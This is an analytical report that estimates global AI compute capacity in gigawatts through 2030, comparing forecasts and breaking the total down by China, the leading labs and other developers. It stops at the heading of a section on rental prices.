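Chip sales are the most reliable starting point because a handful of suppliers sell nearly all AI chips and most of them publish their revenue. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is growth of about 2.5 times a year, down from roughly 6 times in 2023, when the H100 first sold in volume. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia records sales of its Rubin systems.

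This rate measures growth in capacity additions, while Epoch AI's older figure of 3.3 times a year since 2022 measures growth in total capacity. Total capacity's growth rate moves toward that of additions over time, so projecting the older figure to 2030 would greatly overestimate capacity.

Neither figure is a growth rate for gigawatts, which grow more slowly because newer chips do more work per watt:

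growth in gigawatts = growth in computing power ÷ growth in computing power per watt

If the average chip sold goes from the GB200's 1.2 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt to Rubin's 3.5 million in two years, computing power per watt grows by a factor of 1.7 a year, and the gigawatts sold grow by a factor of about 1.5 a year.

We need the gigawatts sold in one recent year to turn this into a total. In a comparison of Huawei and Nvidia, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, up from 4.5 million sold in 2025. Each chip uses between 2,090 watts of IT power (a GB200) and 2,500 watts (a Rubin), so the 2026 chips need 12–15 GW. Nvidia supplies about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, so all suppliers together will sell roughly 20 GW of chips that year, or a little more if rival chips do less work per watt.

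| Year | IT power of chips sold that year | Total sold by year-end |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | | 21 GW |
| 2026 | 20 GW | 41 GW |
| 2027 | 30 GW | 71 GW |
| 2028 | 45 GW | 116 GW |
| 2029 | 68 GW | 184 GW |
| 2030 | 101 GW | 285 GW |

If chips take one or two quarters to install, 230–255 GW would be running at the end of 2030.

The result depends heavily on the growth rate. Between the H100 and the GB200, computing power per watt rose by a factor of only about 1.3 a year. At that pace, keeping up Epoch AI's trend would mean adding 1.9 times as many gigawatts each year as the year before, and the total would reach about 550 GW by 2030. The 260 GW added in 2030 alone would cost about $10 trillion at $38 billion per gigawatt. A sales trend is a good guide for a year or two, but over five years it tends to overstate the total because it doesn't account for limits on chips, power or money.

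### Forecasts of supply

Some forecasters expect growth to slow. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2026 scenario about Europe's place in AI, starts from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 and reaches about 370 GW "by 2031." Annual growth in the total falls from 2.2 times to 1.25 times, mainly because of a shortage of the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print advanced chips.

"By 2031" could mean the start or the end of that year. The growth rates suggest the start, which makes this a forecast for the end of 2030. If the growth rate falls by the same proportion each year, five years of growth turn 30 GW into 376 GW, almost exactly the published 373 GW. Six years would give more than 600 GW.

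Europe 2031 adapted its forecast from one that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025 with its AI 2027 scenario, and cites that earlier forecast as 435 GW by 2030. The underlying supply model, Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), forecast 15 GW at the end of 2025, 29 GW in 2026 and 62 GW in 2027. Its 2025 figure for computing power, 18 million H100-equivalents, was close to the 20 million that Epoch AI later counted. But its 2025 figure in gigawatts was only half of Epoch AI's, because it assumed that each H100-equivalent needed much less electricity.

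The 435 GW figure also requires faster growth after 2027 than Dean expected. Dean expected a shortage of wafers, the silicon discs from which factories cut chips, to slow growth in chip production to around 1.25 times a year. If annual additions grow at that rate from 33 GW in 2027, total capacity reaches about 220 GW by the end of 2030. Reaching 435 GW would require additions to grow about 1.8 times a year. I would give the 435 GW figure little weight, since Europe 2031 has replaced it with a lower one.

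The most widely repeated recent estimates are additions of about 30 GW in 2026, 50 GW in 2027 and 70 GW in 2028. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, gave them in an August 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called 80 GW the upper bound for 2028 and expected 90–100 GW in 2029. He gave no figure for 2030 but thought additions could keep rising.

In the same interview he agreed that the world would have over 200 GW by the end of 2028. His additions for 2026 through 2028 come to 150 GW, so that total would require more than 50 GW at the start of 2026, well above even the 30 GW of facility power. His additions are therefore safer to use than his total. Adding them to the 17 GW of IT power that was running at the end of 2025 gives 167 GW at the end of 2028. Another 95 GW in 2029 and an assumed 110 GW in 2030 bring the total to about 370 GW.

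That is correct only if Patel means IT power. *Dylan Patel from SemiAnalysis at Dwarkesh* (Kandek, 2026) summarizes an earlier interview in which Patel estimated that the United States would add about 20 GW of "critical IT capacity" in 2026. Patel says the United States gets 70% of new watts, so the world would add about 29 GW, close to his 30 GW. However, the chip count above gives only about 20 GW of IT power for 2026. If his 30 GW is facility power, it equals 23 GW of IT power, which is much closer to that count. The total for 2030 would then be about 290 GW.

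### Adding up data centers

A list of data centers can show whether companies are building enough space for the chips, though it works best for capacity that is already running. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reports that in September 2026 its database covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, at 86 sites. The database has since grown to 96 sites with 15.1 GW of IT power. If those 96 sites hold about 44% of the world's gigawatts, the world had roughly 34 GW running in late 2026, twice as much as at the end of 2025, which suggests additions of about 20 GW a year. The estimate is rough because the largest sites have newer, more efficient chips than average, so their share of the world's gigawatts is probably below 44%.

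For later years, a list of sites can overstate or understate capacity. It overstates capacity when companies announce campuses that they build late, build smaller than planned or never build. The Information reported in late 2025 that people in the industry had begun calling such projects "bragawatts." At the time, the developer of OpenAI's Abilene site expected 1.2 GW by mid-2026, but only 0.3 GW was operating in April 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hoped for 250 GW by 2033, but a world total should not include that figure.

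But a list also leaves out sites that no one has announced yet. Construction takes about two years, so much of 2030's capacity doesn't need a site until 2028. JPMorgan estimates that US firms made deals for 4 GW of AI data centers in 2024 and 9 GW in 2025. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs still projected 100 GW or more in the United States by 2030, nearly eight times the 13 GW in those deals. If the United States has 70% of the world's capacity, their projection implies at least 140 GW worldwide. That would be about 110 GW of IT power if the banks mean facility power.

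### Modeling demand

McKinsey's *The cost of compute*, published in 2025, estimated how much capacity customers would want. In its main scenario, AI data center capacity reaches 156 GW by 2030, up 125 GW from a starting point of 31 GW in 2025. The slower and faster scenarios add 78 GW and 205 GW, for totals of 109 GW and 236 GW. McKinsey doesn't say what its gigawatts measure, but the starting point is close to Epoch AI's 30 GW of facility power.

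The forecast depends on how useful AI turns out to be for businesses, which McKinsey calls a key uncertainty. It also assumes that when developers find more efficient ways to train and run models, they use the savings for more experiments and training, so they need about as much capacity as before.

Demand models tend to leave out uses that don't exist yet. McKinsey made its forecast before AI agents became a large business, and Patel's additions would take the world past 156 GW during 2028. Demand models can also overstate capacity when suppliers can't meet demand. McKinsey's low scenario partly covers this, because it allows for supply problems as well as weak demand.

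### One date and one definition

The table below converts each forecast to IT power at the end of 2030. I divided facility power by 1.3, except for Europe 2031, whose starting point of 30 GW is IT power multiplied by 1.4. There I divided by 1.4, then subtracted one or two quarters of sales to account for chips not yet installed.

| Forecast | Made | As published | IT power, end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
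| McKinsey, slower demand | 2025 | 109 GW by 2030 | 84 GW |
| McKinsey, main scenario | 2025 | 156 GW by 2030 | 120 GW |
| McKinsey, faster demand | 2025 | 236 GW by 2030 | 182 GW |
| AI Futures Project | April 2025 | 435 GW by 2030 | 335 GW |
| Europe 2031 | 2026 | 373 GW by 2031 | 240–255 GW |
| Patel, if facility power | August 2026 | 30, 50, 70 and 90–100 GW a year | 290 GW |
| Patel, if IT power | August 2026 | The same | 370 GW |
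| Epoch AI's sales trend, extended | October 2026 | 2.5 times a year in computing power | 230–255 GW |

The 2026 estimates range from 230 to 370 GW, a narrower spread than the headline figures. They aren't fully independent, since Europe 2031 starts from Epoch AI's data and uses Patel's estimate of EUV output. They could all be too high if a single supplier falls behind.

A reasonable middle estimate of the world's AI capacity in 2030 is 270 GW, with a low case of 180 GW and a high case of 370 GW. The low case is close to McKinsey's fastest scenario, and is roughly what the world would reach if annual additions held at just under 40 GW a year after 2027. The high case treats Patel's figures as IT power. Retirements hardly matter at this scale, because scrapping every chip running at the end of 2025 would remove only 17 GW.

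### China's share today

Europe 2031 used Epoch AI's database of chip owners to calculate that China has about 11.5% of the world's AI capacity in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100-equivalents. Of the chips sold by the end of 2025, that is about 2.4 GW of IT power and 1 million H100-equivalents. The shares differ because the chips that China can get use more electricity for the same work. Epoch AI's sales data show by how much:

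| Chip | Power of the chip alone | H100-equivalents | Watts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 700 W | 1 | 700 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 700 W | 0.77 | 910 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 400 W | 0.35 | 1,130 |
| Nvidia H20 | 400 W | 0.15 | 2,670 |

The H20 is the extreme case. Nvidia designed it for China under US export rules that limited computing power, so it has 15% of an H100's rated performance but uses more than half as much electricity. Huawei's chips are less efficient because SMIC, which makes them, can't buy the machines that print the smallest transistors.

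The gap is similar for whole data centers. Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of IT power and about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 0.48 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, well under half the figure for a GB200.

Both shares are probably a little low. Epoch AI counts the Nvidia chips made for the Chinese market and all of Huawei's Ascend chips, but it doesn't explicitly model chips smuggled into mainland China.

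### Chinese chip output to 2030

Europe 2031 assumes that China's share of the world's AI capacity, measured in gigawatts, will rise to about 15% by 2031. It takes the figure from unpublished work by the AI Futures Project and doesn't explain how it was derived, so we need to check whether Chinese factories could supply that much. Fifteen percent of 270 GW is about 40 GW, so China would have to add about 38 GW in five years.

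China is adding AI capacity slowly at first. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s, or less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia will produce. At the efficiency of the Inner Mongolia campus, those chips would need just under 2 GW, which fits Patel's estimate that China gets less than 10% of new AI power capacity.

The shortage is mainly in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside an AI chip that supplies it with data. SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC's capacity for advanced processors will grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, enough for tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if Huawei got all of it. But only about 240,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips use Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and the rest depend on smuggled HBM or a stockpile of foreign HBM that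 will run out in 2026.

Estimates of China's capacity differ mainly on how fast it can replace that stockpile. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make chips equivalent to about 1 million H100s in 2028 if it used only Chinese HBM. Huawei would get about two-thirds of that HBM, so all Chinese designers together might reach 1.5 million. Those chips would need about 3 GW at the campus's efficiency, and less if newer chips are more efficient. Patel expects 5–10 GW of Chinese-made chips that year. Smuggled HBM and chips with slower memory could account for some of the difference.

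Patel called it "completely reasonable" that China could add 50 GW in 2029, some of it bought from abroad. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, Huawei makes chips equivalent to 12–18 million H100s. Those chips would need 25–38 GW at the efficiency of the Inner Mongolia campus, or half as much if efficiency doubles.

If China adds about 13 GW from 2026 to 2028, it needs another 25 GW in 2029 and 2030 to reach a 15% share. Patel's estimate would put China well above 15%, while Epoch AI's optimistic case would bring it close to 15%. If memory supply grows more slowly, China's share would be nearer 10%. I assume 15% in the rest of this section, which is more likely to be too high than too low if Epoch AI is right about memory.

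Even with 15% of the gigawatts, China would have a much smaller share of the computing power. Patel estimates that 50 GW of mostly Chinese chips would provide as much computing power as about 20 GW of American ones. At that ratio, China's 40 GW would equal 16 GW of American chips, or 6–7% of the world's total computing power.

### What the export rules change

In late 2026, China was legally buying almost no American AI chips. The United States bans sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese customers. In January, it began reviewing applications for the older H200 one by one under a deal with a tariff attached. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) describes the deal as routing the chips through the United States so the government could collect 25%.

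From December 2025 to May 2026, U.S. officials approved licenses for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China. The records list them as "Approved, not shipped," according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). If they were all H200s, they would need about 1.3 GW and have as much computing power as all the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026.

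Few of them seem to have arrived. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25 and then stopped shipping, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At about $25,000 each, that is roughly 100,000 chips, or 0.14 GW. Nvidia didn't explain the halt or say whether it was permanent.

The two governments had also made the chips hard to use. Tom's Hardware reported that US rules required buyers to keep their H200s in China, while Beijing told Chinese technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad.

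A reversal could matter for a few years. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting 3 million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than its own factories could make until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Those chips would need about 4.4 GW, which would nearly triple China's capacity at the end of 2025 but is less than 2% of the world's in 2030.

Limits on selling AI chips to China barely change the world total, because chip factories outside China already run close to full capacity and a chip that Nvidia can't sell in China goes to another buyer. Limits on selling HBM and chipmaking machines to China do lower the total, because China then makes fewer chips and no one else makes more.

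For the same reason, faster growth in China doesn't have to leave less for everyone else. If Chinese factories beat expectations by 20 GW, most of that is new capacity, so a forecaster should add it to the world total before subtracting China's capacity. Raising China's percentage while keeping the total fixed would wrongly lower the estimate for other countries.

### Capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad

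Until November 2026, Chinese companies that couldn't buy Blackwell chips could legally rent any number of them from cloud providers. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) estimates these rentals at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure includes all the rentable chips in the world that American AI labs don't use, so it would be correct only if Chinese companies rented every one. The lower figure comes from deals that journalists and companies have reported. King thinks the lower figure is probably close to the truth, and the policy newsletter ChinaTalk estimates about 1 million.

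Rentals change China's share of computing power more than its share of gigawatts, because the rented chips are more efficient than the ones it owns. The 670,000 to 1 million H100-equivalents it rents come to 0.7–1.1 GW, assuming the same ratio as OpenAI's fleet, 0.92 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt.

| China's share at the end of 2025 | In gigawatts | In H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese customers own | 11.5% | 5% |
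| Owned chips plus rentals abroad | 15–17% | 8–10% |

These estimates predate the rule the United States issued on November 16, 2026. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) describes the rule as an attempt to stop Chinese companies from getting advanced American chips through overseas data centers. If it works, most of this capacity will go to other tenants. But US officials have a harder time checking chips in Malaysia than sales by Nvidia, and Chinese companies have a strong reason to look for ways around the rule.

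### How much is outside China

"Outside China" can refer to where the chips are or to who controls their use. If ByteDance rents all of a data center in Malaysia, the data center is outside China by location but counts as China's by control. The table assumes that China has 15% of the world's gigawatts in 2030 and that Chinese companies rent another 4% abroad, about the same share as at the end of 2025.

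| IT power, end of 2030 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 180 GW | 270 GW | 370 GW |
| Located in China | 27 GW | 40 GW | 55 GW |
| Located outside China | 153 GW | 230 GW | 315 GW |
| Rented abroad by Chinese companies | 7 GW | 11 GW | 15 GW |
| Outside China and not under Chinese control | 146 GW | 219 GW | 300 GW |

If the November rule ended all rentals, the last row would rise to match the third. In the middle case, the choice of definition changes the answer by at most 11 GW, and using 10% instead of 15% for China's share changes it by about 14 GW. The uncertainty about the world total is several times larger.

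To estimate the capacity left to other developers, it is better to count capacity by who controls it than by where it is, because a chip that a Chinese company has rented isn't available to anyone else. Counted by control, the middle estimate is about 220 GW, before subtracting what OpenAI and Anthropic use. Location is the right basis for questions about power grids or which government can regulate a site.

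## Calculating what remains for other developers outside China

On the middle estimates, developers outside China other than OpenAI and Anthropic will have about 166 GW of AI capacity at the end of 2030, or three-fifths of the world's total. This is the world total minus China's share, both from the previous section, and minus the two labs' planned 45–60 GW.

| IT power, end of 2030 | Low | Middle | High |
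|---|---|---|---|
| World | 180 GW | 270 GW | 370 GW |
| China, including chips rented abroad | 34 GW | 51 GW | 70 GW |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 45–60 GW | 45–60 GW | 45–60 GW |
| Residual capacity | 86–101 GW | 159–174 GW | 240–255 GW |

Starting from a published world total instead requires removing China's share first. The table below subtracts 15% for China, makes no adjustment for rentals abroad, and then subtracts the same 45–60 GW.

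| Published world total | Residual without conversion | Residual in IT power |
|---|---|---|
| 156 GW (McKinsey, main scenario) | 73–88 GW | 42–57 GW |
| 296 GW (Europe 2031, a year before its 370 GW) | 192–207 GW | 120–135 GW |
| 435 GW (AI Futures Project, 2025) | 310–325 GW | 225–240 GW |

The middle row divides 370 GW by 1.25, the growth factor for one year. An earlier version of Europe 2031's forecast supports this step, because it gave 300 GW for 2030 and 373 GW for 2031. The unconverted column subtracts the labs' IT power from a world total that is probably facility power, which inflates every result. With McKinsey's total, the error is more than half of the true residual.

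### Which input matters most

Each row below changes one input of the middle case, with the two labs at 52.5 GW.

| Change | Residual | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| World total of 180 GW | 93 GW | −73 GW |
| World total of 370 GW | 247 GW | +81 GW |
| Labs take half of all capacity added after 2026 | 93 GW | −73 GW |
| Labs at 45 GW or 60 GW | 174 or 159 GW | ±7.5 GW |
| Labs' plans are facility power | 178 GW | +12 GW |
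| China's own share is 10% or 20% | 180 or 153 GW | ±13.5 GW |
| Chinese companies rent nothing abroad | 177 GW | +11 GW |

If the labs keep to their plans, the world total affects how much capacity is left for other developers outside China about ten times as much as the difference between the labs' low and high cases. But the labs could go well beyond their plans. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis estimated that the two labs would take about 30% of the capacity added in 2026 and 40–50% in 2027. If they kept taking half of new capacity, they would have about 126 GW in 2030, which would reduce what is left for others as much as building 90 GW less worldwide.

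The inputs are also correlated. If a chip shortage held the world to 180 GW, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably still get their 60 GW by outbidding others, leaving 86 GW. If weak demand held it to 180 GW instead, the two labs would probably miss their own targets too, and if they reached only 37 GW, 109 GW would remain.

### Who used the world's compute at the end of 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic had 3.3 GW between them at the end of 2025. That is 11% of the widely quoted world total of 30 GW, but Epoch AI puts their share of operating compute at 15–20%.

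The difference comes from the denominator, because Epoch AI's 30 GW is facility power for every chip sold. The labs account for 15% of the 21 GW of IT power and 19% of the 17 GW that was running. Counting in H100-equivalents gives almost the same share, 18%, or 2.9 million out of about 16 million.

The table uses the median estimates from Epoch AI for the five developers with the most compute.

| User, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of 16 million |
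|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 4% |
| Everyone else, including China | 9.9 million | 62% |

So most of the world's AI compute went to uses other than building and running the leading labs' models. Epoch AI doesn't break down the last row, but lists smaller language-model developers, companies running open-weight models (models that anyone can download), and AI for images, audio, biology, robotics and recommendations as likely users. If chips take two quarters to install instead of one, only 12 million were running, and the five labs' share rises from 38% to about half.

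### The 80% illustration

The middle case gives OpenAI and Anthropic 17–22% of the world's gigawatts in 2030, far from the 80% of computing power in the illustration by Epoch AI. There the two labs start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

The exact result after five years is 84%.

The illustration assumes OpenAI keeps growing as it did through 2025, while the residual table uses the labs' stated building plans. To reach its 30 GW target, OpenAI's capacity in gigawatts needs to grow by a factor of only about 1.7 a year. If computing power per watt also grows by a factor of 1.7 a year, as it would between the GB200 and Rubin, OpenAI's computing power would triple each year instead of quadrupling. The world's gigawatts also grow by a factor of 1.7 a year in the middle case, so OpenAI would keep its 2025 share of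 11%.

The two approaches give similar estimates for longer than you would expect from their endpoints. For 2026 to 2028, the world column below uses the chip sales trend from the previous section, allowing one quarter for installation.

| End of year | Two labs' plans | World | Share under plans | Share in the illustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3.3 GW | 17 GW | 19% | 20% |
| 2026 | about 10 GW | 35 GW | 29% | 27% |
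| 2027 | 17–22 GW | 62 GW | 27–35% | 36% |
| 2028 | about 31 GW | 103 GW | 30% | 47% |
| 2030 | 45–60 GW | 270 GW | 17–22% | 84% |

The last row looks wrong for both. Under the illustration, the labs would have about 227 GW in 2030, more than the 219 GW that China doesn't control, which would leave nothing for other uses such as Google's search engine. Epoch AI calls the illustration naive and uses it instead to argue that within a few years the labs will run out of other people's compute to take over. After that, they can grow only as fast as the world's total compute. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling would then require spending on AI infrastructure to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

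The plans, by contrast, look too low. Under them, the two labs would add only 14–29 GW of the 167 GW that the world adds in 2029 and 2030, after taking around a third of new capacity in 2026. Nothing in their recent growth suggests such a slowdown. Their spending on compute was still growing three- to fourfold a year in November 2026, according to Epoch AI. More likely, the labs haven't yet announced most of what they will buy for 2030.

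If the labs instead keep the 30% share implied by their plans for 2028, they will have 81 GW in 2030 and the residual will be 138 GW. About 140–165 GW is therefore a better central estimate than 166 GW alone.

Whether the labs can go much further depends mainly on price. Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a megawatt of compute costs $10–15 million for a year and that Anthropic had earned as much as $50 million from the same amount. That gap lets the labs outbid almost anyone. But Patel thought they would have to pay $25–50 million per megawatt to get 70% of the market in 2028, because other companies can make money at today's prices by running open-weight models. He also doubted that Google, Meta and Amazon would sell that much, and thought regulators might delay the labs' best models, which would reduce what the labs could pay.

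The best test of these two estimates will be how much of the capacity added in 2028 goes to OpenAI and Anthropic. Their share is roughly a quarter under their plans and nearly two-thirds in the illustration. If they take more than half, the residual calculated from their plans is much too high. If they take a quarter or less, the illustration is wrong, because their share will have stopped rising. Contracts signed during 2027 should show which is happening, because labs usually buy compute a year or more ahead.

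### Dividing up the residual

Large technology companies will keep much of the residual for themselves. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, up from 63% in early 2024. If each group of owners keeps its 2025 share of the capacity outside China, the 230 GW located there in the middle case divides as follows:

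| Owner | Capacity in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Google | 60 GW |
| Meta | 28 GW |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle | 84 GW |
| SpaceX | 7 GW |
| Neoclouds, governments and everyone else | 51 GW |

This is an extrapolation and not a forecast of any company's plans. It also treats shares of computing power as shares of gigawatts.

Most of the labs' 52.5 GW is inside the five largest owners' data centers. Amazon, for example, owns the campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Anthropic uses. Subtracting the owners' 172 GW in the table from the residual would therefore count much of the labs' capacity twice, and taking both figures from the 219 GW outside Chinese control would leave minus 6 GW. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented compute to the cloud company, while its estimates of chip users assign it to the tenant, so an analyst has to use one of the two methods throughout.

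Some capacity passes through more than two companies. Microsoft rents chips from neoclouds and rents them out again. Google rents TPUs to Anthropic and has signed a contract to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX. The next table divides the residual by final user to avoid counting the same capacity twice.

| Final user | Capacity in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, including customers' use of its models | 28 GW |
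| Google's search, advertising and other products | 13 GW |
| Meta's AI lab | 15 GW |
| Meta's advertising and recommendation systems | 13 GW |
| SpaceX | 7 GW |
| Everyone else | 90 GW |
| Total | 166 GW |

The split for Google comes from Epoch AI's model for 2025. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models used 35% of the half of Google's compute that serves its cloud business, through products sold to businesses, and 57% of the other half. That makes DeepMind's overall share 46%, though it could be from 32% to 67%. The rest of the cloud half, about 20 GW in 2030, goes to outside customers such as Anthropic.

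The evidence for Meta is thinner. Epoch AI assigns 52% of Meta's own fleet to its AI lab, with a range of 33–81%. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would support its core business, and analysts estimated that recommendation systems used 50–60% of its GPUs. Later that year, Meta made its AI lab a much higher priority.

Advertising and recommendations take about 26 GW, a sixth of the residual, if we include all of Google's other products. Advertising and recommendation systems run on the same chips as language models, and some use large models of a similar design. They are also very profitable, with Meta's advertising bringing in more than $200 billion a year, so a developer that wanted to rent these chips would have to offer more than the chips earn from ads.

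SpaceX is the hardest of these companies to project because it changed its business in 2026. It had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents by mid-year, and Epoch AI estimates that its own lab could use 1.1 million of them after the lease to Anthropic. Google's 110,000 GPUs account for another 280,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects the larger of SpaceX's two main sites to reach about 1.8 million by early 2027, but SpaceX's own lab won't necessarily get more.

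The last row includes Microsoft's and Amazon's own labs and products because neither company publishes enough data to separate them. Any capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic get beyond 52.5 GW would mostly come from the capacity in this row, since the clouds supply both labs. If the two labs reach 81 GW, everyone else would have about 60 GW instead of 90 GW.

### Europe, the Gulf, India and elsewhere

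Governments usually care about where the chips are. Europe 2031 projects about 21 GW in Europe by 2031, or slightly over 5% of the world's total, and about 11% in other countries outside the United States and China. Applying its shares to the middle case gives this division by location:

| Location | Share | IT power in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 68% | 185 GW |
| China | 15% | 40 GW |
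| Europe | 6% | 15 GW |
| Everywhere else | 11% | 30 GW |

Outside Europe, the projection rests on gigawatt-scale announcements that add up to almost 24 GW:

| Country | Announced |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 5 GW |
| India | 5 GW |
| South Korea | 4 GW |
| Canada | 3.6 GW |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.5 GW |
| Brazil | 2.5 GW |

Europe 2031 assumes that companies will build most of the announced European projects. Europe's capacity would have to grow from about 2 GW at the end of 2026 to almost 21 GW at the end of 2031, multiplying by about 1.6 each year. France would have 37% of the total.

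The record so far is poor. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) found that all the major publicly reported AI data centers in Europe combined appeared to have less computing power than New Carlisle. The European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its program for large AI clusters in June 2025. A year later, no one had started building. South Korea had no major AI cluster known to be operating.

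Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) shows that most of the chips planned outside the largest private fleets have only been announced. It tracks about 2.1 million of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips in publicly known projects. By July 2026, operators were running 100,000 of them and installing another 309,000. The remaining 1.66 million were only announced, including up to 600,000 for the Saudi company HUMAIN and 260,000 for South Korea's national program. HUMAIN's chips would need about 1.3 GW and South Korea's less than 0.6 GW, so even the largest national projects are small compared with OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans.

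The 166 GW already includes all of this capacity. A Microsoft data center in France, for example, counts toward both Europe's total here and Microsoft's total above. Some regional capacity will also serve the two labs. The index includes 100,000 chips for Stargate Norway, which is part of OpenAI's construction program. A government that wants compute for local developers therefore has to secure the right to use a data center's compute as well as the data center itself.

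### How much is uncommitted

Much of the capacity that will exist in 2030 has no tenant yet because no one has ordered the chips, but most of it will have one by the time it opens. Patel explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a typical cloud company finds a customer first, then uses the customer's commitment to borrow the money for construction. Meta and SpaceX are exceptions because they can pay for data centers before they know who will use them. Patel expects them to rent any spare capacity to whoever pays most, which will often be OpenAI or Anthropic.

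Revenue at CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, gives a rough upper limit on what smaller tenants get. The company's two biggest customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, provided 65% of its revenue in early 2026, according to Epoch AI. No other customer provided more than 10%. The remaining 35% came from everyone else, and many of those customers had long contracts too.

The 2030 calculation starts with the 60–90 GW that remains for everyone else. At the middle case's growth rate, about 43% of that capacity, or 26–38 GW, will be less than a year old at the end of the year. If 10–35% of this newer capacity is open to new tenants, they can compete for 3–13 GW. The 35% comes from CoreWeave, but the 10% is an assumption.

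Expiring contracts will add a little uncommitted capacity. Contracts typically last five years, so those for chips installed in 2025 end in 2030. But all the chips running worldwide at the end of 2025 total only 17 GW, many are used by their owners, and they do about a quarter as much work per watt as Rubin. Including expiring contracts, a reasonable estimate of uncommitted capacity in 2030 is 3–15 GW, or 2–10% of the residual.

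The same method gives much less for 2027. The world adds about 30 GW that year, of which the two labs' plans take around 10 GW and China about 3 GW. Everyone other than Google, Meta and SpaceX gets about 9 GW of the rest, and 1–3 GW of that is open to new tenants. These figures could easily be off by a factor of two, but they leave little room for several new developers that each want a gigawatt.

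### What a developer that wants 1 GW could get

One gigawatt is far more than most developers have today. Patel told the Dwarkesh Podcast that leading Chinese labs other than ByteDance have 100–200 MW each. Mistral, a French developer, has a new cluster of 13,800 GPUs, or about 30 MW. Reflection AI, an American startup, pays SpaceX $150 million a month, which would buy about 40 MW at the rate Google pays SpaceX.

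Large sites are also rare. The 99 data centers that Epoch AI tracks average 160 MW of IT power. The five largest planned campuses should reach 1.5–2.3 GW each in 2027 or 2028 (Epoch AI, 2026), and each already has an owner or tenant among the companies discussed above. A new developer would probably have to spread a gigawatt of capacity over several sites, which works well for serving users but makes a single large training run harder.

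During 2027, a well-funded developer could realistically rent 50–200 MW from existing clouds. A gigawatt would take a third or more of the capacity open to new tenants that year, and the price would be high. Google's lease from SpaceX costs $920 million a month for about 0.23 GW, or $48 billion per gigawatt-year, which is over three times the rate OpenAI paid in 2025.

Ordering new capacity is cheaper but slower. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data center takes about 22 months to go from approval to running its first chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 months in the United States and two to three years in most other countries. The Emirati estimate doesn't include possible delays from the war in Iran. The rest of a site's chips take longer. OpenAI's Abilene site received its first chips in June 2025 and had only 0.3 GW running the following April.

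A developer that gets approval for a US project in early 2027 can therefore expect its first few hundred megawatts in early 2029 and the full gigawatt around 2030. It could save up to a year by taking over a project already under construction. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a one-year delay costs the owner of a 100 MW US site $543 million, or more than 5% of the site's lifetime value.

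The contract may be harder to get than the site. At OpenAI's 2025 price, 1 GW for five years costs about $73 billion, and lenders will want to know that the tenant can pay. Anthropic reached 1.4 GW when its annualized revenue was about $9 billion. A developer with much less revenue would need financial backing from a government, a parent company or a chip supplier. Nvidia has a reason to help, since it doesn't want to depend on a few giant customers. In Sequoia Capital's *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI’s Real 100x*, Patel describes Nvidia's funding of neoclouds as an effort to keep a few buyers from dominating the market.

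With that backing and an order placed by 2028, a handful of developers could realistically each have 1 GW in 2030. At the low end of the estimate for uncommitted capacity, there would be room for only three.

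## Checking whether compute is short now: prices, rationing and idle chips

If only 1–3 GW will be open to new tenants in 2027, chips should already be hard to rent in late 2026. The five signs to check, starting with the easiest to look up, are rental prices, waiting times and contract lengths, limits on paying users, cloud companies' backlogs, and idle chips. Idle chips are the best evidence against a shortage, but owners rarely report them.

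### Rental prices

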